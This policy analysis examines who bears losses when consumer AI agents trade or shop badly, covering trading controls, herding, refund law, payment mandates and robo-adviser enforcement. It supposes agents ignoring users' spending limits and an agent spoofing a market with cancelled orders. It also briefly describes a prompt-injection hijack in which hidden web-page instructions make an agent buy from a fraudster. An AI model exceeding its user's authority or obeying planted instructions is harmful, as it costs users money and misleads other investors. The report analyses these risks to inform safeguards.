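ESMA expects hard blocks that a trader cannot override, and recommends soft blocks that warn at a lower threshold. It also says firms should compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, the check Knight lacked.

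The rules are less clear about who must do all this for a consumer agent. The duties fall on investment firms, not private customers. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, so a broker offering an in-app agent would struggle to blame the model's developer. ESMA adds that a firm executing an order started by another market participant's algorithm is also engaged in algorithmic trading. That could cover a broker executing orders from a customer's outside agent, but ESMA's example involves two firms, and ESMA may not have considered customers using chatbots.

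*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes the lawyer Christiana Aristidou, who thinks some agents could already fall under these rules. She wants brokers to extend their stress tests to prompts that an agent might misunderstand. That would be hard, because users can phrase an instruction in many ways and a language model may respond differently each time.

ESMA's comments on AI suggest a more practical approach, which is for firms to set limits that account for the full range of signals their systems might receive, including those from generative AI. A broker can do this without predicting what a model will decide, because it only has to ensure that the worst order the model could send is tolerable.

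### India's rules for retail algorithms

India has gone further than the United States or the EU in applying such controls to ordinary investors. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, makes a company that supplies trading algorithms through a broker's connection the broker's legal agent. The broker must handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading and monitor the connection for prohibited activity.

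Stock exchanges must approve each algorithm, and every automated order carries an identifier from the exchange. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use the identifier to stop all its orders across all accounts. Suppliers do not need a SEBI licence just to provide algorithms, but they must register with the exchanges.

The requirements are stricter for "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning the user cannot see. The supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A consumer agent built on a language model seems to fit this category. Developers update their models often, so a supplier might have to register the same agent many times a year. It is also unclear whether a user's new instruction would count as a change of logic.

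Investors who write their own programs have more freedom. They must register an algorithm only if it sends more than ten orders a second, and they may share a registered algorithm only with close family. Below that rate they can use a generic identifier, according to *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India*, a guide from the Indian broker FYERS. FYERS also requires its customers to connect from a fixed internet address, log in with two-factor authentication every day and avoid market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

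The daily login prevents a forgotten agent from trading for months. The threshold would do little for the user in the $10,000 example, whose agent placed only four orders. Regulators designed the threshold for fast programs, not for a language model that makes a few poor decisions a week.

SEBI's rules were due in August 2025, but most brokers needed more time to change their systems. In a September circular, SEBI (2025) set milestones and barred brokers who missed them from taking on new customers for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April. It is too early to tell whether the framework has reduced investors' losses, but brokers have been able to put it into practice. SEBI has lately tended to relax its limits on the number of orders, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

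### Kill switches at the Bank of England

In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, brought these older safeguards into the debate about agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, Breeden (2026) said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) described this as a shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

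Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule. Her concern was financial stability, so these guardrails would not protect an individual customer from a week of losses. She also noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

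*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, considers a broader kind of kill switch. It points out that an AI system without access to payments or banking can do little on a large scale, so authorities could restrain a dangerous agent by having card networks and banks cut it off.

### Which controls would have saved the $4,000

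Suppose the agent in the $10,000 example, told never to lose more than 10%, placed four options orders of $1,000 each at the market price, and every option expired worthless.

| Control | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Price collar | None, because the prices were normal |
| Limit of $1,000 per order | None, because each order was within it |
| Cash or credit limit | None, because the account held $10,000 |
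| Limit on orders per second | None, unless the orders came almost at once |
| Duplicate-order check | Might stop identical orders sent close together |
| Kill switch | Saves the money not yet spent, if someone uses it in time |
| No new orders once the account falls to $9,000 | Depends on when the agent bought the options |
| Limit of $1,000 on all money spent on options | Reduces the loss to $1,000 |
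| No options | Prevents the loss |

The controls in the first five rows resemble those that regulators already require. They would have done almost nothing, because they catch orders that look abnormal and these orders looked like thousands of others that brokers accept every day.

A limit on total losses is closest to what the user wanted, but it can be hard to enforce. If the agent had bought each option after the previous one expired, the limit would have blocked the second purchase and the user would have lost $1,000. If it had bought all four on the same morning, it would have spent the money before the account showed any loss. To enforce the limit, the broker would have had to sell the options once they had lost a quarter of their value, but an option can lose far more than that overnight, while the market is closed.

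A limit on the amount spent on options is easy to program and avoids this difficulty, because a buyer cannot lose more than the purchase price. But someone has to translate "never lose more than 10%" into that limit. In the example, only the agent made that translation, so the user's limit was much like Knight's $2 million cap, a number with no connection to the system that placed the orders.

The user could choose the limit from a menu when opening the account. A rule might require brokers to offer limits on losses and on risky assets, and to enforce them outside the model. Such a rule would cost little and leave users free to take risks. If the broker had to choose the limits itself, it would need to ask about the user's savings, aims and experience, and would then be judging suitability.

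Tight limits can also do damage. Shares often fall by 10% in an ordinary downturn, and a forced sale would turn a temporary fall in an index fund into a permanent loss. If many customers chose the same limit, their accounts would all sell at once and push prices down further.

### Agents that trade alike

Agents selling at the same time is a danger even without shared limits, because many agents run on the same few models. Of ten major brokers and platforms that accept outside agents through MCP, nine allow Claude, according to Adoni. Agents that run on the same model and receive the same news might buy and sell together.

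Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with seven language models. Each model responded to 64 market scenarios that varied in recent price moves, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the share's price and its true value. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading explained by that gap, since trading on it moves the price toward the share's true value. They then measured how closely the models agreed in the rest of their trading.

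If those leftover decisions were independent, they would cancel out in a large crowd. For *N* agents with an average correlation *ρ* and an individual variance *σ*², the variance of the average decision is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the experiment, the individual variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. A hundred independent agents would have brought the variance down to about 0.0002, but with these agents it could not fall below 0.010, however many there were.

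Pairs of more capable models agreed more. Pairs from the same company did not agree significantly more than other pairs, so spreading customers across Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini might not reduce agreement much. This result is tentative because seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Agreement can also be appropriate, since two models may both be right to react to an analyst's report.

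Ross and colleagues next put agents into a simulated market for one stock, alongside traders who traded at random. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as AI agents made up more of the market. They then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in that test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

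A real market would probably not go so wrong, because it has investors who can profit by trading against a mistaken crowd. The simulation had no such investors and no dissenting news. Other experiments are more reassuring. The agents in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) relied more on fundamentals than people did, varied less in their strategies and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders create. Both findings can be true, because traders who think alike make a market calmer when they are right and more fragile when they are all wrong.

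In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are having language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project, which is still under way, aims to find out what makes the models act alike, whether they amplify market stress and which interventions change their behaviour.

For now, consumer agents manage too little money to move the market as a whole. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company sold in 20 minutes in 2010. But agents could more easily move the prices of thinly traded shares. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to look for little-known companies in the AI supply chain, and if thousands of agents picked the same few, their orders could move those companies' share prices.

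Limits on individual accounts would not prevent that, because each order would be small. A broker could add up the orders from all its customers' agents, but it would not see orders placed through other brokers. India's exchanges can see more, because their identifiers show which orders come from the same algorithm. Circuit breakers don't need this information, but they trigger only after prices have moved a long way.

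### Manipulation without a manipulator

An agent can also harm other investors by misleading them. Suppose a user tells an agent to sell a thinly traded share for the best price it can get. The agent places several large buy orders, which make the share look popular and push up its price, then sells the user's holding and cancels the buy orders. A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing, which US law defines for futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

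Prosecutors have proved intent in cases about trading software by showing what the trader asked for. In 2015, Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted of spoofing at a criminal trial. The programmer who built his system testified that Coscia wanted some of its orders to work like a decoy. The user in this example asked only for a good price, and neither the developer nor the deployer may have known that the agent would try spoofing.

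The Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog see the same difficulty in the wider ban on manipulating commodity markets, which requires intentional or reckless conduct. The CFTC told firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to their use of AI but did not explain whose intent counts when software acts alone. The lawyers think Robinhood's clause putting all risk on the customer may be meant to cover legal violations too, but a contract with a broker cannot establish the intent a prosecutor has to prove.

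Recklessness might fill part of the gap. A user who received a warning about the cancelled orders and let the agent continue would have a weak defence, as would a deployer that ignored repeated complaints. The gap is smaller in EU law, because regulators can penalise orders that send a false or misleading signal to the market even if they can't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

A broker can look for agents that repeatedly place and cancel large orders, and suspend their access while it investigates, without first settling the question of intent. Aristidou told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance. Surveillance works best when the whole pattern appears in one account. If an agent bought through one broker and sold through another, each firm would see only half of the pattern, and the exchange or a regulator would have to combine the two.

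## The case for refund and liability rules when an agent spends wrongly

Risk controls will not stop every bad purchase. A customer who has lost money usually wants it back more than they want a regulator to decide whether a firm breached a duty. Supporters of refund and liability rules therefore want the law to settle in advance who pays. The customer would not have to prove that anyone was careless or disloyal, and the firm that had to pay would have a reason to prevent such losses.

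US law already makes banks bear most losses from fraudulent electronic transfers. Congress set this rule in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, when electronic payments were new. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that Congress considered fraud as grave an error as a bank inventing a transaction, and required the bank to correct it at its own cost. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US bank trade group, credits the law in its 2026 white paper *Agentic AI Payments* with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

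Agents already spend enough for mistakes to matter. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping is the most common use of Meta's Muse agent and that the average purchase is over $200.

Robinhood's cake example shows how far current refund rights go. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy cake ingredients for under $50, and the agent spends $480.

### The cake on a credit card

A user tells an agent to spend no more than $50, but the agent spends more, using a virtual credit card with a monthly limit of $500. The card issuer has no reason to decline the payment because the $50 limit appears only in the user's instruction. The shop then delivers everything the agent ordered.

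Regulation Z, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, caps a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats use as unauthorised only if someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

Actual authority is the permission the user gave, which here stopped at $50. Implied authority covers the choices needed to carry out an instruction, such as which brand of flour to buy. Apparent authority depends on what the user's conduct leads others to believe. A shop that receives a valid card from the user's agent cannot see the $50 limit, so the agent appears to have authority to spend the whole $480. The law firm Goodwin's client alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that this broad standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

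The rule's official commentary covers a cardholder who lends a card to a relative who then spends more than agreed. The cardholder is liable until they tell the issuer that the relative may no longer use the card. By analogy, a user who deletes the virtual card after the delivery can prevent another purchase but still owes the $480.

The user probably can't win the dispute by arguing that software, unlike a relative, is not a person, because unauthorised use must be by a person other than the cardholder. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the purchase, and if the company behind the agent counts as the person, the user gave that company the card. However, Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, describes the authority test as untested for AI agents.

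Keeping the ingredients would further weaken the user's claim, because the user would have benefited from the purchase. Courts can interpret "benefit" broadly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even if a third person had made the charges.

Paying the bill without complaint can also create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an accounting manager got a company card without her employer's approval and charged more than $133,000 in personal spending. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the employer lost its protection for later charges by repeatedly paying the bills after the statements had listed her spending. Failing to read the statements would not have been enough on its own. A user who keeps paying for an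 agent's overspending could face the same argument, though the court noted that automatic payment without notice might be different.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, which, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the agent had ordered two bags of flour and the shop had sent twenty, the user could dispute the charge within 60 days of the statement and withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. But here the shop sent what the agent ordered, so the user's complaint is about the agent, and the billing error rules cover only the seller and the card company.

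### The cake by bank debit or stablecoin

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a bank account. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if another person initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. This test seems more favourable to the user because apparent authority does not matter.

Most of that advantage disappears because the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if such a person exceeds the authority given, so on that reading the user bears the whole $480.

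Without the exclusion, a user who reported the payment within two business days of discovering it would owe at most $50, and one who reported it within 60 days would owe at most $500. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank cannot use its contract to impose greater liability than Regulation E allows. But this rule only preserves rights that the regulation already gives, and the regulation may give the user none here.

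The Consumer Bankers Association treats it as an open question whether connecting an agent triggers the exclusion. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, warns that banks could have to cover agents' mistakes, since Regulation E also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error that banks must correct. That argument looks weak for the cake purchase, because the bank sent the right amount to the right shop.

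Users have even less protection when an agent pays with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. If the agent pays from a wallet that the user controls, the user has no card issuer to ask for a refund and ordinarily cannot reverse the payment once the blockchain has recorded it. The user would have to persuade the shop to send the money back. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to interpret Regulation E as covering some stablecoin payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

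The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose these newer payment systems because they cost less. A user who doesn't specify a payment method could therefore give up card protections for a small discount without choosing to.

### Overspending, misreading and hijacking

The example so far assumes that the agent ignored a clear limit, but it could also have misread the instruction. If it took "under $50" to mean $50 per ingredient, it could have bought ten ingredients at $48 each and spent $480 while staying within the limit as it understood it.

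PYMNTS points out that a customer might call this purchase unauthorised while the bank calls it valid. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that agents will cause more disputes over such unexpected or unwanted purchases. The wording of the mandate matters more in these disputes than when an agent ignores a limit, because the bank can argue that the user never set a clear limit.

Hijacking is different because an outsider causes the purchase. A fraudster might steal the card details from the agent, or hide instructions on a web page for the agent to buy $480 of goods from the fraudster's shop. Both regulations protect people when a thief obtains their card details by fraud.

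Hidden instructions are harder to classify because the fraudster may never obtain the card. For credit cards, Regulation Z's commentary covers anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which could include the person who wrote the hidden text. For debit cards, Regulation E's commentary mentions only someone who obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. The same fraud could therefore lead to a refund if the agent used a credit card but a dispute if it used a debit card.

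| What went wrong | Credit card | Bank debit | Stablecoin from the user's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the $50 limit | User probably pays | User probably pays | User depends on the shop's goodwill |
| Agent reads it as $50 per ingredient | User probably pays, with a weaker complaint | User probably pays, with a weaker complaint | User depends on the shop's goodwill |
| Fraudster steals the card or account details | Issuer bears all but $50 at most | Bank bears most of the loss if the user reports it promptly | No card issuer or bank to provide a refund |
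| Fraudster plants instructions for the agent | User has a good claim | Unclear | No card issuer or bank to provide a refund |

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Many of these disputes depend on what the user authorised, and a chat message can be poor evidence of that. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds records, called mandates, that the parties can check.

The records rely on digital signatures. The user's device signs a record with a private key stored on it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the device signed that exact text. If somebody later changes $50 to $500, the signature no longer matches.

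For each purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* links a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, to a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. A user who will not be present for the purchase can set limits in advance through an "open" Payment Mandate. According to Eco, these limits can include a budget, permitted payees, a date range and a maximum number of repeat purchases. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts, which the parties can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

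If the user had signed a total budget of $50, a $480 payment would have failed the check. Even if a faulty system had let it through, the user would have had strong evidence that the agent exceeded its authority.

A signed mandate is less useful when the agent misreads the user, because the agent's software may have to turn the user's request into the limits that the user signs. If it mistakenly writes "$50 per ingredient" and the user approves without noticing, the record will support the bank. A hijacked agent could not increase the signed budget, but it could spend that budget at the fraudster's shop unless the mandate restricted the payees.

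No record can cover every condition. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. AP2's designers describe the protocol as a source of evidence that payment networks can use to establish who is accountable, and do not claim that it settles such disputes.

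### How Visa and Mastercard identify agents

The card networks also need to know which agent is paying. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a registered key. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens, which are substitute card numbers tied to a particular agent and the user's permissions.

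Goodwin reports that Visa's rules go beyond identity and require a company offering agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. If the company behind the cake purchase had followed these rules, it would have enforced the $50 as a limit.

The systems are still separate, though in September Visa, Mastercard and Ant International were working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because that probably won't happen.

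Fortune (2026) notes that a retailer may recognise the company that provides an agent without knowing which agent placed the order or whether the user had authorised that agent. EMVCo, the technical standards body that the card networks own, is developing a way for merchants and card issuers to see what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

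The card networks have not yet adapted their dispute rules to AI agents. Their zero-liability policies spare cardholders even the $50 they could owe under Regulation Z, but cover only unauthorised transactions. Worldpay, a payment processor, says it is largely unresolved how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms should share losses other than plain fraud. Goodwin thinks a company that follows the network rules will probably avoid the network's fines, but that a customer could still sue the company if its agent exceeded its authority.

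A card network can choose to protect users more than the law requires. American Express launched a scheme called Agent Purchase Protection in April, according to State of AI. Voluntary protection can arrive faster than legislation, but the company that offers it decides what it covers.

Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, helped put forward a set of "know your agent" questions about identity, authority, records and liability, as Carolan notes. Good records could answer most of them for the cake purchase. The card account would identify the user, a signed mandate would prove the $50 limit, and the receipts would show the $480 purchase. But deciding who is liable for the other $430 would require a contract or a legal rule.

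### The position in Europe and Britain

The EU's current payments directive, PSD2, requires a payment provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way the payer and provider agreed. If their contract lets an agent give that consent, an agent's purchase could count as authorised even if it broke a limit the user had given only to the agent.

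A security rule in PSD2 might stop the purchase first. It normally requires two forms of identification for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a particular amount and payee, so the user would see the full price and could refuse. Providers can skip this check in some cases, including certain low-risk payments. Companies have a reason to use these exemptions, because an agent that waits for a fingerprint each time has little discretion.

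PSD2 also has a refund right that would be a useful model. Customers can recover some authorised payments that a merchant initiates, such as a hotel charge after checkout, if they had not agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to claim. The right probably doesn't cover the cake, because the agent accepted an exact price. A version for agents could depend on whether the user could reasonably have expected the price under the mandate they gave.

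A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Under the agreed rules, customers would get refunds if fraudsters tricked them by posing as their payment provider. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it would have to reimburse providers for refunding the victims. These rules concern fraud, so they would help little when a user's own agent overspends. PSD2 remains in force for now because the regulation has a transition period before it applies.

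British payment law is similar to PSD2 because the UK adopted the directive before leaving the EU. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 adds a rule much like the American one, under which customers can be liable for all spending by someone who obtained the card with their consent.

Section 75 of that Act makes the card lender share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract. It applies to items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. It would not help in the cake example, because the shop did nothing wrong. Even if the shop had broken the contract, none of the ten ingredients would have qualified, because each cost only £48.

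Ordinary consumer law may be more helpful. Shoppers in the EU and the UK can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The user could send back the flour and cake tins but probably not the eggs and cream, because the right to cancel doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly.

### Electronic-transactions and product liability law

Two general laws might fill these gaps. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that most US states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. The user therefore cannot get out of a purchase just because no person read the order.

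Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

This provision would help someone who typed "20" instead of "2" on a shop's website that had no confirmation page. In the cake example, the user made no typing error, and the user's own agent made the mistake. If the shop's website showed the agent a final total before payment, the shop could also argue that it had offered a chance to correct the order. A court would have to read the provision very broadly to cover the cake.

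The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so defective agents fall within its scope. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability. The user might have a claim if the agent wiped their family photos, but the loss of an extra $430 falls outside the directive. National contract and negligence laws still apply, but the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

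US product liability law is similarly limited, because courts generally bar tort claims over a defective product when the only loss is financial. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium also doubted that many people would bring small claims, given the cost and the arbitration clauses in most online contracts.

### Careless users and merchants left with the cost

Broad refund rights could encourage careless instructions. A user might write "get me something nice for the party", eat half the food and then claim that the agent exceeded its authority. Goodwin expects that some customers who merely dislike what an agent chose will call it a failure of delivery so that they can dispute the charge.

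Refund rules could borrow from payment law to give users some reason to be careful. Users could bear the first $50 of a loss, and the EU makes customers bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if they were grossly negligent. A rule could also limit refunds to breaches of a recorded instruction, such as a price limit or a list of permitted shops. This would leave many honest misunderstandings without a refund, but it would make claims easier to check and encourage deployers to offer clear limits.

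The harder objection is that the wrong firm might pay. When a card issuer refunds a disputed purchase, the merchant usually bears the cost. In the cake example, a small shop could lose $480 even though it filled the order correctly. If it had too many such disputes, its payment processor could penalise it or drop it. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent platform, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power.

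The company that deployed the agent is better placed than the shop to bear the loss. It can test the agent, set spending limits that the agent cannot override, and spread the cost of mistakes across its customers. A law could require the card issuer to refund the user quickly and then recover the money from the deployer. Under a related British rule, in force since October 2024, the banks or payment firms that send and receive a fraudulent transfer split the cost of refunding most victims, up to £85,000.

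Deployers would probably respond with higher prices or more approval requests. Goodwin notes that reviewing the terms of every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. If the user had built the agent alone, there would also be no deployer to charge, and it would be hard to justify making the bank or shop pay for that user's faulty software.

For now, US regulators seem unlikely to write such a rule. Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on agents as of November. It also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued in September against new laws for AI agents but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. The US law firm FBT Gibbons suggests that companies allocate these losses by contract in the meantime. That could settle disputes between businesses, but customers have little power to negotiate terms.

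### Why refunds work poorly for investment losses

Payment rules would not require a refund of the $4,000 in the $10,000 example. The CFPB's *§ 1005.3 Coverage* excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.3 Coverage* gives a telephone order to a stockbroker as an example. The regulation can still apply when someone buys groceries with a debit card linked to a brokerage account. So it could cover the cake purchase but not the options trade, even if both used the same account.

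There are practical reasons for treating them differently. A shop may be able to take back unopened flour and resell it. The investor on the other side of an options trade made no mistake and is entitled to keep the profit. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, but the agent bought the four options at normal prices.

Refunds would also encourage the one-sided gambling that defenders of user responsibility warn about. An options trade that is equally likely to gain or lose $4,000 breaks even on average, but if users could reclaim their losses, they would gain an average of $2,000, all at the firm's expense.

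A narrower rule could work for clear breaches. If the user had banned options and the broker's agent bought them anyway, the broker could restore the account to its earlier value. If the user had set an enforceable limit of 10% on total losses, the broker could pay $3,000 to bring the account back to $9,000. The rule would have to subtract any gains from the same breach and fix a date for measuring the loss. Otherwise, a user who noticed the mistake could wait to see whether the price recovered while the broker bore the risk of further losses. The rule would not help a user who had only asked the agent to grow the money "steadily", because no record could show how much risk that word allowed.

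## Whether adviser duties work on software: the record of robo-advisers

Refunds suit shopping better than investing, so investors depend more on duties that prevent bad trades. Robo-advisers are the best available test of whether such duties work when software makes the decisions. Firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront have run them for more than a decade and owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. The SEC has inspected these firms and penalised several, and economists have measured how robo-advice changes people's portfolios.

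### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser's client fills in a form, choosing a goal, saying when they will need the money, and often answering questions about income and attitude to losses. The program uses the answers to choose a split between shares and bonds. In a letter to the SEC, Betterment (2023) said it generally recommends more shares for a distant goal such as retirement and more bonds for an emergency fund. Clients can change the split, but the app warns them if their choice looks too risky or too cautious for the goal.

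The firm decides in advance which investments the program may use. Most are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually hold a large collection of shares or bonds. To combine them, most robo-advisers build on a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, according to D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*. Let *w* be the proportion of the client's money in each fund, *μ* the funds' expected returns, and *Σ* a table of how much each fund's returns vary and how closely the funds move together. Then

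expected return = *w*ᵀ*μ*, and variance = *w*ᵀ*Σw*.

The program looks for the mix of investments with the lowest volatility for a given expected return. Suppose a share fund has a volatility of 20% a year, a bond fund has 5%, and the two move independently. A portfolio split equally between them has a volatility of about 10%, less than the 12.5% average of the two, because one fund's losses often coincide with the other's gains.

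If shares later rise above their target portion of the portfolio, the program can put new deposits and dividends into bonds or sell some shares. Betterment also offers a setting that gradually moves a client into bonds as the goal approaches.

The user in the $10,000 example could not have typed "grow this steadily, never lose more than 10%" into such a form. They would have chosen a goal and a date and received a mix of funds. The program could not have bought options, because the firm had not listed any. The user could still have lost more than 10% in a bad year, since an ordinary mix of shares and bonds can fall that far.

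### The SEC's 2017 guidance

In February 2017, the SEC (2017) published staff guidance for robo-advisers. Staff confirmed that these firms are fiduciaries and suggested how to meet existing duties on disclosure, suitability and compliance, but wrote no new rules, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers* explains.

SEC staff wanted firms to explain clearly how their algorithms choose portfolios, including the algorithms' assumptions and limits. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017), staff also asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gathered enough information to give advice in the client's best interest, and what to do about contradictory answers, such as wanting both high growth and no losses. If a firm let clients pick a portfolio other than the one it recommended, staff suggested that it explain its recommendation.

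The compliance suggestions covered testing the code before release, monitoring it afterwards and supervising any outside company that wrote it. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Guidance to Robo-Advisers* adds that staff expected firms to plan for cybersecurity risks and for the lack of human contact.

A broker could follow most of this guidance for an in-app agent. The suggestion about outside companies is especially relevant, because these agents run on models that OpenAI and Anthropic developed.

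### Four enforcement cases

Two of the four main cases concern tax-loss harvesting, a service that sells investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. If a fund falls from $1,000 to $800, the program sells it and buys a similar fund, and the client can subtract the $200 loss from taxable gains. US tax law disallows the loss in a wash sale, where the investor buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale.

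Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that its software did not do this between October 2012 and mid-May 2016. Wash sales could occur when the program rebalanced a portfolio or a client placed an order. They occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using its tax-loss harvesting service, but made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, paid a $250,000 penalty. The SEC also faulted the firm for paying bloggers about $97,000 to refer clients without making the required disclosures.

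Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, exaggerated its results. It advertised a return of 4.2% a year for its clients in 2014 and 2015, compared with a loss of 0.53% for a "Robo-Index" of two rivals. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), Hedgeable left more than 96% of its client accounts out of its own figure and estimated the rivals' returns from information on their websites. It also presented two-year totals as annual returns, so even by its own method the 4.2% should have been 2.07%. Hedgeable paid $80,000. The SEC did not estimate clients' losses. It announced the two cases together in December 2018 as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

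The largest case concerned a conflict of interest. Schwab, a US broker, advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. The program held part of each client's money in cash at a Schwab bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. Schwab told clients that the amount of cash came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

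Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to the clients, of which $135 million was a penalty. It told the Retirement Income Journal (2022) that it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash, and that it did not hide how it made money. Schwab was charged with failing to disclose how this arrangement affected returns, so it might have been able to keep the same portfolios if it had explained that effect properly.

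Betterment's case is the closest to a software failure. It had promised clients that it would check their accounts for tax losses every day. In January 2016 it began checking each account every other trading day because of limits on trading volume, but some of its marketing still promised daily checks until 2019. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) puts clients' losses at about $1.9 million in potential tax benefits. Clients who combined Betterment's portfolio with another manager's lost about $1 million more because of a restriction Betterment had not disclosed.

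Two coding errors also switched the service off for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on, at a cost of about $1.1 million. Betterment discovered one error because a client asked about it and the other because an outside adviser did. Each had lasted more than two and a half years. The firm initially gave some clients partial credits and others nothing.

In total, more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million, or roughly $160 each. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which the SEC arranged to distribute to affected clients. Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested.

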